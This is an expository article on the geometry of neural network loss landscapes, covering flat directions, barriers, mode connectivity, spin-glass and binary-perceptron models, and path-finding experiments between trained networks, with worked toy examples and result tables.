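# The large-scale structure of neural network loss landscapes: connected, high-dimensional low-loss regions

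## Loss, parameter space and the set of low-loss solutions

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of them produces some average error on the training data, called the loss. If each weight is a coordinate, a network is one point in a space with as many dimensions as it has weights. The loss landscape is the surface over this space whose height at each point is the loss, and training moves the network downhill on it. In 2018, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, and independently a group led by Timur Garipov, joined separately trained networks by paths along which the loss hardly rose. Researchers had long pictured the low places as isolated pits, as Crisostomi recounts in *Model Merging* (2026).

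Researchers now describe the set of low-loss solutions as many separate minima, one connected region, a collection of intersecting high-dimensional wedges, or a single basin that appears once the neurons are suitably relabelled. Some of the disagreement is factual, and some arises because "flat", "connected" and "basin" refer to different properties that are easy to confuse.

### The loss and how training lowers it

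Write θ for the parameter vector, the list of all the weights. For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the training loss as

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where f(x; θ) is the network's output and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The test loss is the same average over examples that training did not use, and performance on such examples is what the field means by generalisation. A solution is the parameter vector at which a training run ends with low training loss. For a sense of scale, one of the image classifiers that Draxler and colleagues studied has about a million weights and sorts small pictures into ten classes. Guessing evenly among the classes gives a loss of 2.3. After training, the loss was 0.0008 on the training pictures and 0.25 on the test pictures, with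 5.6% of the test pictures misclassified.

A much smaller network is enough to show most of the geometry. Let it have one input, one hidden neuron and one output, with no nonlinearity, so that it multiplies the input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Train it on a single example, input 1 and answer 1, with squared error. The loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Parameter space is now a plane, and the loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

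Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step multiplies the gradient, which is the vector of slopes, by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Here the gradient is (2b(ab − 1), 2a(ab − 1)), which equals (−0.75, −0.75) at (0.5, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the next point is (0.575, 0.575), and the loss falls from 0.56 to 0.45. Further steps approach (1, 1). Starting at (−0.5, −0.5) leads to (−1, −1) instead.

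With millions of examples, calculating the full gradient at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the minibatch. The error in the estimate is called minibatch noise. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work in which smaller, and so noisier, minibatches bias training more strongly towards gently curved solutions. Huang and Deng stress that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and varies from place to place. Because of this noise, two runs from the same starting point can end at different solutions.

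A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no small move lowers the loss, and a saddle point if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The toy loss has a saddle point at the origin, where its value is 1. From there, the loss falls in both directions along the line a = b and rises in both directions along the line a = −b. Descent that starts exactly on the line a = −b converges to the origin, but with even the slightest displacement off that line, it eventually reaches one of the two zero-loss curves.

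### Flat and sharp directions

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures curvature. It has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. Moving a distance d from a critical point along an eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λd². If every eigenvalue is positive, the critical point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, as at the origin of the toy loss, where the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. If an eigenvalue is zero, the change in loss along that eigenvector depends on higher-order terms, so the Hessian alone may not show whether the point is a minimum.

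The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every solution of the toy example. At the point (a, 1/a), its diagonal entries are 2/a² and 2a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2. Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the sum of the diagonal entries, 2(a² + 1/a²). The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is tangent to the curve of solutions. Directions like this one, in which the loss rises slowly, are called flat, and directions in which it rises steeply are called sharp.

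At (1, 1) the sharp eigenvalue is 4. Adding 0.1 to both weights moves along the sharp direction and raises the loss to 0.044. Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting it from the other moves along the flat direction, where the eigenvalue is zero, and raises the loss to only 0.0001. A step ten times as long in the flat direction reaches (2, 0), where the loss is 1, because the curve of solutions bends away from the straight line. A zero eigenvalue by itself therefore guarantees a nearly constant loss only for very small steps.

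Solutions that compute the same function can also differ in sharpness. At (10, 0.1) the network still returns its input unchanged, but the sharp eigenvalue is about 200, compared with 4 at (1, 1). Networks with ReLU neurons, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, allow the same rescaling between layers, and Huang and Deng warn that naive measures of sharpness are unreliable for this reason. Sharpness still affects gradient descent. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 minus the learning rate times the eigenvalue. At a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is 0.6 at (1, 1), so errors shrink. At (10, 0.1) it is about −19, so errors grow and gradient descent cannot settle there.

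Huang and Deng report that measurements of trained deep networks consistently show a few large Hessian eigenvalues and many close to zero. The nearly flat directions need not stay flat over a useful distance, as the move to (2, 0) illustrates, but *Flat oceans* (2026) offers evidence that many do. It identifies directions in which the weights can change over finite distances with only bounded changes in the network's output. These directions account for more than 99.9% of the numerically zero directions of the Hessian in the networks it examined.

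### Low-loss regions and barriers

Real training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero, so the natural object to study is a low-loss region: all the parameter vectors whose loss is at or below a stated threshold, or a connected part of that set. The threshold can determine whether the set is connected. In the toy example, any threshold below 1 leaves two pieces, one around each curve. At a threshold of 1 they join, because the loss is exactly 1 wherever a or b is zero. No path between the pieces stays below 1, since any continuous path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a = 0.

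The height of such an obstacle between two solutions A and B is the barrier. On the straight line between them it is

barrier(A, B) = the maximum, over t from 0 to 1, of L((1 − t)A + tB) − [(1 − t)L(A) + tL(B)].

The first term is the loss of the network whose weights are a blend of A's and B's. The bracket is the same blend of their two losses. For a curved path, points on the path replace the blended weights. *Manifold Metric* (2024) takes the straight-line definition from *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, by Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021). A function is convex, or bowl-like, if no pair of points has a positive barrier between them. This condition is the inequality that Yunis (2026) uses in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* to explain why neural networks fall outside the classical theory of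 optimisation.

Some papers instead subtract the average of the two end losses. *BUMP* (2026) and Crisostomi both do so, and both require the two end losses to be about equal. When the end losses differ, the two formulas can give different barriers. For example, if the loss climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, the formula above gives a barrier of 0 and the version with the average gives 0.1. Experimenters also need a tolerance for small increases. Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), measured classification error instead of loss and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

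The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses the origin, so its barrier is 1. The line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has a higher barrier, even though both ends lie on the same curve of zero-loss solutions. Halfway along it, the weights are (5.5, 0.55), their product is about 3, and the loss is 4.1. Moving the far end to (100, 0.01) raises the barrier to about 600. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) proved that if the last two layers allow such rescaling and a zero-loss solution exists, the straight line between two solutions on the same connected piece can have an arbitrarily high barrier. Their construction needs very large weights, and they suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the solution set, which would explain why experiments find low barriers.

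The barrier comes from changing both layers at once. If a is held fixed, the toy loss is a parabola in b, which has no barrier. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) proves that, under squared loss, blending the weights of a single layer also never creates a barrier in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers.

### A second neuron opens a path

Now give the toy network a second hidden neuron, with its own weights a₂ and b₂. The output adds the two contributions, and the loss becomes

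L = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)².

Points have four coordinates, written in the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂). One equation on four numbers leaves a three-dimensional surface of zero-loss points, and at each of them the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue and three zeros. The old solutions survive as (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), with the second neuron idle. A zero-loss path now joins them:

1. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. Nothing changes in the output, because b₂ is still 0. The point is (1, 1, 1, 0).
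2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1 at the same rate. The contributions always add up to 1, and the second neuron has taken over. The point is (1, 0, 1, 1).
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1. With b₁ at 0 the first neuron has no effect, so it is free to change sign. The path passes through (0, 0, 1, 1) and reaches (−1, 0, 1, 1).
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering b₂ from 1 to 0 at the same rate. The first neuron resumes the work with both signs reversed. The point is (−1, −1, 1, 0).
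5. Lower a₂ to 0, which ends the path at (−1, −1, 0, 0).

A smooth version is (cos φ, cos φ, sin φ, sin φ) as φ runs from 0 to 180 degrees; the loss is zero throughout because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1.

The entire surface is connected. If u = (a + b)/2 and v = (a − b)/2 for each neuron, then ab = u² − v². With one neuron, zero loss requires u² = 1 + v², so each v allows two values of u, one positive and one negative, with a gap between them. With two neurons, it requires u₁² + u₂² = 1 + v₁² + v₂², so for each choice of v₁ and v₂, the pair (u₁, u₂) can lie anywhere on a circle, which is connected.

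*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) counts, for every linear network, the connected pieces formed by the weights that represent a given linear map. If the map's rank equals the width r of the narrowest layer, input and output included, there are 2ᵏ pieces, where k is the number of hidden layers of width r. For example, layer widths of 1, 1, 1 give two pieces, and widths of 1, 2, 1 give one.

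Nonlinear networks can use spare neurons in the same way. Draxler and colleagues describe a small classifier whose two hidden neurons can swap roles without changing the network's function, but the network misclassifies at least one example along every continuous path between the two arrangements. Adding a third neuron that stands in during the swap avoids these errors. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves a general result of this kind. If a network has no spare neurons and only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons, then adding one neuron to each layer connects all the reordered copies within a single zero-loss set. These arguments make connectedness plausible for large networks with spare capacity, but experiments are needed to establish whether the solutions SGD finds in practice are connected.

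### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The solutions lie in a flat, connected region" may mean that a solution has flat directions around it, that some low-loss path joins two solutions, or that the straight line between them is low. The existence of a low-loss path, usually curved, is mode connectivity, and the path itself is a connector. Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the straight line has no barrier. In the toy networks every solution has at least one flat direction, and that settles neither of the other two properties:

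| Network | Two solutions | Zero-loss path between them | Barrier on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | None | 1 |
| One neuron | (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) | Along the curve ab = 1 | 4.1 |
| Two neurons | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0) | Through (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Two neurons | (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 5, 0) | The straight line itself | 0 |

The extra neuron created a low-loss path between (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), but the straight line between them still crosses the origin, where the loss is 1. This matters when averaging the weights of two networks, because the average is the midpoint of the straight line, and a curved low-loss path does not guarantee low loss there.

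A basin, in the strict sense, is a low-loss region in which the straight line between any two solutions crosses no barrier. Many authors use the word more loosely to mean the region around a trained solution. The two-neuron surface is connected, but it is not a basin in the strict sense.

### Why two dimensions mislead

Drawings of loss landscapes show hills and valleys over a plane. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that intuition formed on such pictures fails in high dimension. Their example is that a random function of one variable has many minima and practically no saddles, whereas for random functions of N variables the ratio of saddles to minima grows exponentially with N.

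When d is large, the angle between two random directions in a space of d dimensions clusters around 90 degrees, with a spread of about 1/√d radians. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces this result back to Émile Borel. For a million parameters, the spread is about 0.001 radians, or 0.06 degrees. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.001 along the fixed direction.

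Random probing is a poor way to explore the loss surface. If a network with a million weights had one Hessian eigenvalue of 4 and all the others zero, the curvature along a random direction would average 0.000004, and the solution would look flat. Random probing can just as easily miss a connecting path that leaves the solution in one particular direction. Draxler and colleagues point out that low-dimensional plots show minima at the bottom of valleys, but their own search found nearly level paths between minima.

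A low-loss set can also have high dimension but little or no volume. The zero-loss surface of the two-neuron network has three of the four available dimensions, so its four-dimensional volume is zero. Allowing a little loss gives the surface some thickness, but in high dimension the resulting volume can still be tiny. If 1,000 of a million directions are sharp, and each confines the weights to a tenth of the range they could otherwise have, the region extends freely in the other 999,000 directions but fills only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space. Small differences in width also compound. If two regions in a million dimensions have the same shape but one is 1% narrower in every direction, the narrower one has about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ of the other's volume.

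## The view that minima are many and separate

In the older view, minima are isolated, and a network's starting point largely determines which one it ends in. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that researchers in the late 1980s and early 1990s worked with fairly small networks that trained unreliably, and that many turned to methods with convex losses partly for that reason. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, cites a result from complexity theory that added to the concern. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist.

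Those researchers worried about poor minima, where the loss is well above the lowest achievable. But minima can be separate without being poor. In the strongest argument for separate minima, large networks nearly always end in good ones.

### Copies of a solution and the barriers between runs

Symmetry alone guarantees many solutions. Reordering the hidden neurons of a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A solution with h distinct neurons in one hidden layer therefore has h! equivalent arrangements, all with the same loss. Ten neurons give 3,628,800 arrangements, and 500 neurons give about 10¹¹³⁴. With several hidden layers, the counts for each layer multiply.

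A minimum can have many copies without those copies being separate. In the two-neuron toy network, the zero-loss arc joins (1, 1, 0, 0) to its reordering (0, 0, 1, 1), although the straight line between them has a barrier of 0.25.

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for such barriers in trained networks. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with two random seeds and measured the loss along the line between the two solutions. The loss had a hump in the middle, and its only minima on the line were at the two ends. Separate pits would produce this hump, but connected solutions can too. In deep linear regression, they found a matching hump between two solutions that lie on a connected set of minima, using the one-neuron toy network as their example.

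They also measured the loss along the line from a network's random starting weights to the solution that training reached from them. In a fully connected digit classifier, the loss along this line instead fell smoothly, in a nearly convex curve, and sampling 200 points within the first and last hundredth of the line revealed no small bumps. Seven kinds of model gave broadly similar results, with minor exceptions. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start of the line, and one generative model had an extra minimum of high loss on the line, but SGD's path stayed well away from it.

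The toy network reproduces both observations. The loss falls steadily from 0.98 to 0 on the way from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), but from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) it must rise to cross the saddle at the origin. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that separate runs differ mainly in how they break the symmetry at that saddle, and that their solutions do not differ fundamentally in quality. On this view, a landscape may have many minima and still be easy to train on, because the loss slopes down from each starting point to one of them.

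But SGD does not follow the straight line, so smooth loss along it shows only that an easy route existed. The smoothness also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed the smoothness for MNIST, but in larger, more modern settings the loss stayed high along most of the line and dropped only close to the solution. A barrier appeared when the line began at weights from early in training.

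### The spin-glass model

If separate runs end in different minima, their similar losses are puzzling. Choromanska and colleagues explained this by relating the loss to the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. This energy is a random function of very many variables, and mathematicians had already worked out where its critical points lie.

The derivation starts by writing the output of a ReLU network as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input to the output and crosses one weight in each layer. It contributes the input multiplied by all the weights along it if every neuron on the way is active. A network with 100 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and one output has 50,000 paths, each crossing two weights.

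Choromanska and colleagues then replaced the data with independent, normally distributed random numbers, one for each path, although in a real network all the paths that leave one input carry the same value. They also assumed that every path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. Averaging over this activity removes the switching on and off that makes the network nonlinear.

Three further assumptions concern the weights. A much smaller set of distinct weights can stand in for the full set with little loss of accuracy; these distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every product of them occurs equally often; and their mean square is fixed, which confines the weight vector to a sphere. Apart from constants, the loss then becomes

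L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H), with (1/Λ) Σ w(i)² = 1.

Here H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights, and each X is an independent normal random number. The sum runs over every ordered choice of H weights, and the whole expression is the energy of the spherical spin glass.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had counted the critical points of this function by index, the number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, which is 0 at a minimum. When Λ is large, all the critical points of low index almost certainly lie in a band just above the global minimum, whose top is at −2Λ√((H−1)/H). For three layers of weights, the band runs from −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ by their formulas, so even the highest minima are within 1.5% of the global minimum. Above the band there are only saddles with many downward directions.

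The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddles of index 1, and saddles of index 2 appear above that. Minima vastly outnumber the low-index saddles. For H = 3, the expected number of minima grows roughly as e^(0.013Λ), which exceeds 10⁵⁷ when Λ is 10,000. Descent should escape the high saddles and stop in the band, and where in the band it stops makes little difference.

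The model also has barriers between its minima. A path from a typical minimum in the band to the global minimum must first climb by an amount that grows in proportion to Λ, and Choromanska and colleagues concluded that finding the global minimum takes exponentially long. This is the strongest form of the view that minima are separate, with an enormous number of almost equally deep minima and barriers that rise as the network grows.

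To test whether minima have similar depths, they trained 1,000 networks, with between 25 and 500 hidden neurons, on reduced images of handwritten digits. Small networks sometimes had a high test loss. Results varied less among larger networks, as they did among larger simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so searching for the lowest possible training loss would bring little benefit.

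None of this work measured the barriers between minima. One would also expect similar losses if the solutions belonged to a single connected region, and Draxler and colleagues later found nearly level paths between minima, which conflict with the model's prediction of growing barriers.

### Saddles instead of poor minima

Dauphin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about poor minima earlier in 2014, without mapping a network onto a spin glass. They relied on Bray and Dean's result that critical points of random high-dimensional functions lie close to a curve along which the fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues rises with the loss. A critical point far above the global minimum is therefore almost certainly a saddle.

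The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix fill a semicircle centred on zero, so half are positive and half negative. At a critical point of a random function, the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues is shifted, and it lies further to the right the lower the loss. A minimum needs all the eigenvalues to be positive, which happens only near the lowest losses. As a rough guide to how rare minima are at higher losses, 100 independent coin flips all come up heads about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

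Saddles can still slow training enough to look like minima. Suppose the steepest downward direction at a saddle has an eigenvalue of −0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1.001, so the displacement takes about 700 steps to double. The loss barely changes during those steps.

To test the prediction, Dauphin and colleagues searched for critical points in a small network trained on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. Loss and the fraction of negative eigenvalues rose together, as predicted, but the eigenvalues did not follow the semicircle distribution exactly, and many were zero.

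This is good evidence that critical points of high loss are saddles in small networks. It is not evidence about whether the good minima are connected, because the argument concerns the curvature at single points rather than the paths between them.

### Where the random model departs from real networks

The spin-glass model discards much of what defines a learning problem. Kawaguchi points out that its loss does not depend on the correct answers, so relabelling every training image at random would leave the landscape unchanged. The model also removes the nonlinearity. Both simplifications rest on assumptions that are false of real networks, in which paths share inputs and the input determines which paths are active.

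The sphere affects the separateness of minima more directly. With one neuron, the toy network's solutions form two continuous curves. The model's constraint, which for two weights is a² + b² = 2, leaves only the isolated points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Kawaguchi notes that without the constraint there can be uncountably many local minima, in which case counting them is no longer a useful description.

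Minima are also isolated in random landscapes such as spin glasses. The Hessian of a spin-glass energy almost surely has no zero eigenvalue at any critical point, so its eigenvalues at a minimum are all positive and no other minimum lies next to it. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports that the Hessians of real networks instead have a few large eigenvalues and many zeros, far from the semicircle distribution that a spin glass implies. The paper also expresses doubt that the average properties of a landscape matter much to gradient methods, which run for far less than exponential time.

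Defenders of the model can reply that it was meant to describe averages. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), which extends the derivation beyond ReLU, explicitly makes this argument. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) observes that the predicted distribution of critical points appears in many applications, even though some of the assumptions are unrealistic.

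That success supports the claim about quality, which does not depend on the minima being separate. Kawaguchi proved, under mild conditions on the data, that every local minimum is global in deep linear networks trained with squared error. The proof extends to ReLU networks under only the two assumptions about path activity. It does not require the minima to be isolated, and in linear networks with spare neurons they form connected surfaces.

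### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

There is rigorous evidence for isolated solutions in a much simpler network, the binary perceptron, which is a single neuron with n weights, each either +1 or −1. Its output is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. It receives random input patterns, each with a randomly chosen correct output of +1 or −1. A solution is a choice of weights that gives the correct output for every pattern. The Hamming distance between two solutions is the number of weights in which they differ.

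The difficulty depends on the density α, the number of patterns per weight. Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 that solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833. Mathematicians needed more than three decades to prove this prediction, as Gong and Li (2026) describe in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*.

In *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, Huang and Kabashima (2014) calculated how many other solutions lie at each distance from a typical solution, meaning one drawn uniformly at random. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They found no other solutions within a certain distance, proportional to n. This held at every positive density, and the distance grew as patterns were added. They concluded that the solution space consists of single points far apart, and that this makes solutions hard for search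 algorithms to find.

Solutions are isolated because every pattern involves every weight. Among the patterns that a solution classifies correctly, a number of order √n are only just correct. Flipping one weight shifts every weighted sum slightly, which gives each of these marginal patterns a fair chance of being misclassified. The chance that they all stay correct is about e^(−c√n) for some constant c, so it is very unlikely that any of the n possible single flips gives another solution. Flipping k weights allows many more combinations but also disturbs the sums more, and when k is a small enough fraction of n, the larger disturbance outweighs the extra combinations.

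The first proofs were for a symmetric variant, in which each weighted sum must stay within a fixed distance of zero. In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) chose a solution, then drew random patterns consistent with it. They showed that this planted solution is isolated, and that the total number of solutions fluctuates so little that the result carries over to ordinary random patterns. Their proof relied on an unproved assumption about the shape of one function. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) removed that assumption in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*.

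In the original, asymmetric perceptron, the typical number of solutions is expected to be exponentially smaller than the average number, so this transfer fails. In October 2026, Gong and Li got around this by letting the number of patterns vary randomly according to a Poisson distribution, which makes different kinds of constraint independent of one another. OpenAI's model GPT-6 proposed this step. Their theorem covers both variants at every positive density. With overwhelming probability, the fraction of solutions that have any other solution within distance δn is at most e^(−c√n), where c and δ are positive constants.

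### Typical solutions and the solutions that algorithms find

Isolated points should be almost impossible to find by changing a few weights at a time. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four simple algorithms that solve the binary perceptron in time almost proportional to its size. The highest density they can solve ranges from 0.69 to 0.75, depending on the algorithm.

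They started from a solution that one of these algorithms had reached and flipped single weights at random, accepting only flips that led to another solution. This walk travelled a distance proportional to n, through a region where the number of solutions grew exponentially with n, whereas an isolated solution would have allowed no moves.

The standard calculation had missed these regions because it weights every solution equally, and isolated solutions vastly outnumber the others. Baldassi and colleagues repeated it, weighting each solution by its number of neighbours raised to a power. Dense clusters then appeared at every density below capacity, and near the core of a cluster almost every setting of the weights was a solution. Their equations behaved differently above a density of about 0.77, and they speculated that at this point a huge connected structure breaks up and the dense cores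 become hard to find.

The clusters also contained better solutions. When a second perceptron supplied the correct answers, so that there was a rule to learn, the solutions that algorithms found made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions. A multilayer network with binary weights showed a similar pattern. It learned the MNIST training set perfectly and misclassified 1.25% of the test digits. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the calculation to weights with more than two levels and again found mostly isolated solutions alongside rare dense regions.

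Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this picture in *Binary perceptron*. At low enough density, the symmetric variant has a cluster of solutions, connected by flips of single weights, that includes solutions differing in every weight. In the asymmetric perceptron, the cluster spans nearly as far. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a solution in such a cluster in time proportional to n². It sets a first block of weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest block by block, choosing each weight by a majority vote among the patterns. The later rounds count only the patterns with the worst running totals.

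Gong and Li show that, at every positive density, any stable algorithm that reliably finds a solution for normally distributed patterns must find one of the rare solutions that have neighbours. An algorithm is stable if its output changes only a little when the patterns change slightly. It is not known whether efficient algorithms stop working at exactly the density where the wide clusters disappear.

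In the binary perceptron at low density, most solutions are isolated, but the solutions that algorithms find are connected. SGD does not pick solutions uniformly, so a proof about typical solutions cannot establish what SGD finds. Likewise, experiments that join SGD's solutions by low-loss paths sample only the solutions that SGD reaches, so they do not show how the rest of the low-loss set is arranged.

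The isolation of the perceptron's solutions also depends on its restricted weights. If the weights can be any real numbers, each pattern confines the weight vector to one side of a plane through the origin, and the solutions are the vectors that satisfy all these conditions. They form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two solutions is also a solution. Ordinary networks have real-valued weights, but their hidden layers destroy this convexity, so neither version of the perceptron can show whether the solutions of ordinary networks are connected.

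## The view that low-loss solutions form one connected region

For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from searching for paths between trained networks. The straight line between two of them usually passes through high loss, so the two groups of 2018 searched for curved paths. Draxler and colleagues conjectured from their results that all parameter vectors with loss below a certain low threshold form a single connected region.

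### An elastic band between two solutions

The best path between solutions A and B is the one with the lowest maximum loss. Nobody can compute it exactly in a million dimensions, so Draxler and colleagues used an approximation that chemists use for molecules. It works on a chain of points called pivots.

1. Place a few pivots at equal distances on the straight line from A to B.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each pivot, remove the part that points along the path, and move the pivot downhill along the rest. Without the removal, pivots would slide towards A and B and leave the high stretch in the middle unsampled.
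3. Space the pivots evenly again. In the original method springs between neighbours did this, hence the name "nudged elastic band".
4. After a round of such steps, measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots. Insert a new pivot where the loss exceeds the interpolated value by more than a fifth of the range of losses on the path.
5. Run 14 rounds, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001.

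One search takes about as much computation as training the network once. The path it finds gives only an upper limit on the barrier, since a lower path may exist. Paths can also be joined. If the path from A to B peaks at a loss of 0.01 and the path from B to C peaks at 0.02, then the combined path from A to C peaks at 0.02. Nine good paths are therefore enough to connect the ten solutions trained for each architecture. Further searches were used to replace the worst path in the set.

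The networks classified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They ranged from plain convolutional networks (CNNs) to ResNets and DenseNets, deep designs in which some connections skip over layers. These are the average training losses:

| Network | CIFAR-10, solutions | CIFAR-10, highest on path | CIFAR-100, solutions | CIFAR-100, highest on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
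| CNN, one layer of 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 1.617 | 1.903 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.353 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 0.043 | 0.298 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

The rises in loss for the deep networks are small compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. When trained on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40-12 first reached a loss below 0.0046 at epoch 205 of 266 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), so the worst point on its paths is about as good as a network late in training. Test error for the deep networks rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

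The rise in loss along the paths looks larger when measured relative to the loss at the solutions. The loss rises by a factor of 1.2 for the smallest CNN and by a factor of about 6 for DenseNet-40-12. Draxler and colleagues consider this ratio hard to interpret because the loss at the solutions can approach zero.

The solutions were different classifiers. In the ResNets and DenseNets, the sets of test images that two solutions misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

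### Training the bend of a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the path itself. They fixed the two solutions, w₁ and w₂, and gave the path one adjustable parameter vector θ, the bend. The simplest such path consists of two straight segments that meet at θ. A smoother one is the quadratic Bézier curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

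Training minimises the average of L(φ(t)) over t. Each step draws a random t, computes the gradient of the loss at φ(t) on a minibatch, multiplies it by 2t(1 − t), and moves θ in the opposite direction. The factor 2t(1 − t) is how strongly θ affects that point of the curve. An epoch usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

In the two-neuron toy network, the straight line from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) has an average loss of 0.53 and a maximum of 1. Among curves with one bend of the form (0, 0, s, s), the average loss is lowest at s ≈ 2.12, where it is 0.02 and the maximum is 0.05. A curve with one bend cannot follow the zero-loss arc exactly, but it avoids most of the barrier.

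The results for large networks were similar. The table gives the highest values at the two solutions, along the straight line between them, and along the Bézier curve. The losses include a small penalty on large weights.

| Network and data | Loss: solutions | Loss: line | Loss: curve | Test error: solutions | Test error: line | Test error: curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 1.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
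| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 7.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80.0% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 66.6% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99.0% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

On the straight line between two VGG-16 solutions, the worst network did no better than guessing among ten classes, while the worst network on the curve performed as well as the solutions. For a recurrent network that predicts the next word, test perplexity, a measure of error for which lower is better, was 79 at the solutions and peaked at 616 on the line but only 84 on the curve.

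Low training loss did not always come with low test error. On the two-segment path for the Wide ResNet, training loss peaked at 0.037, but test error reached 10.4%.

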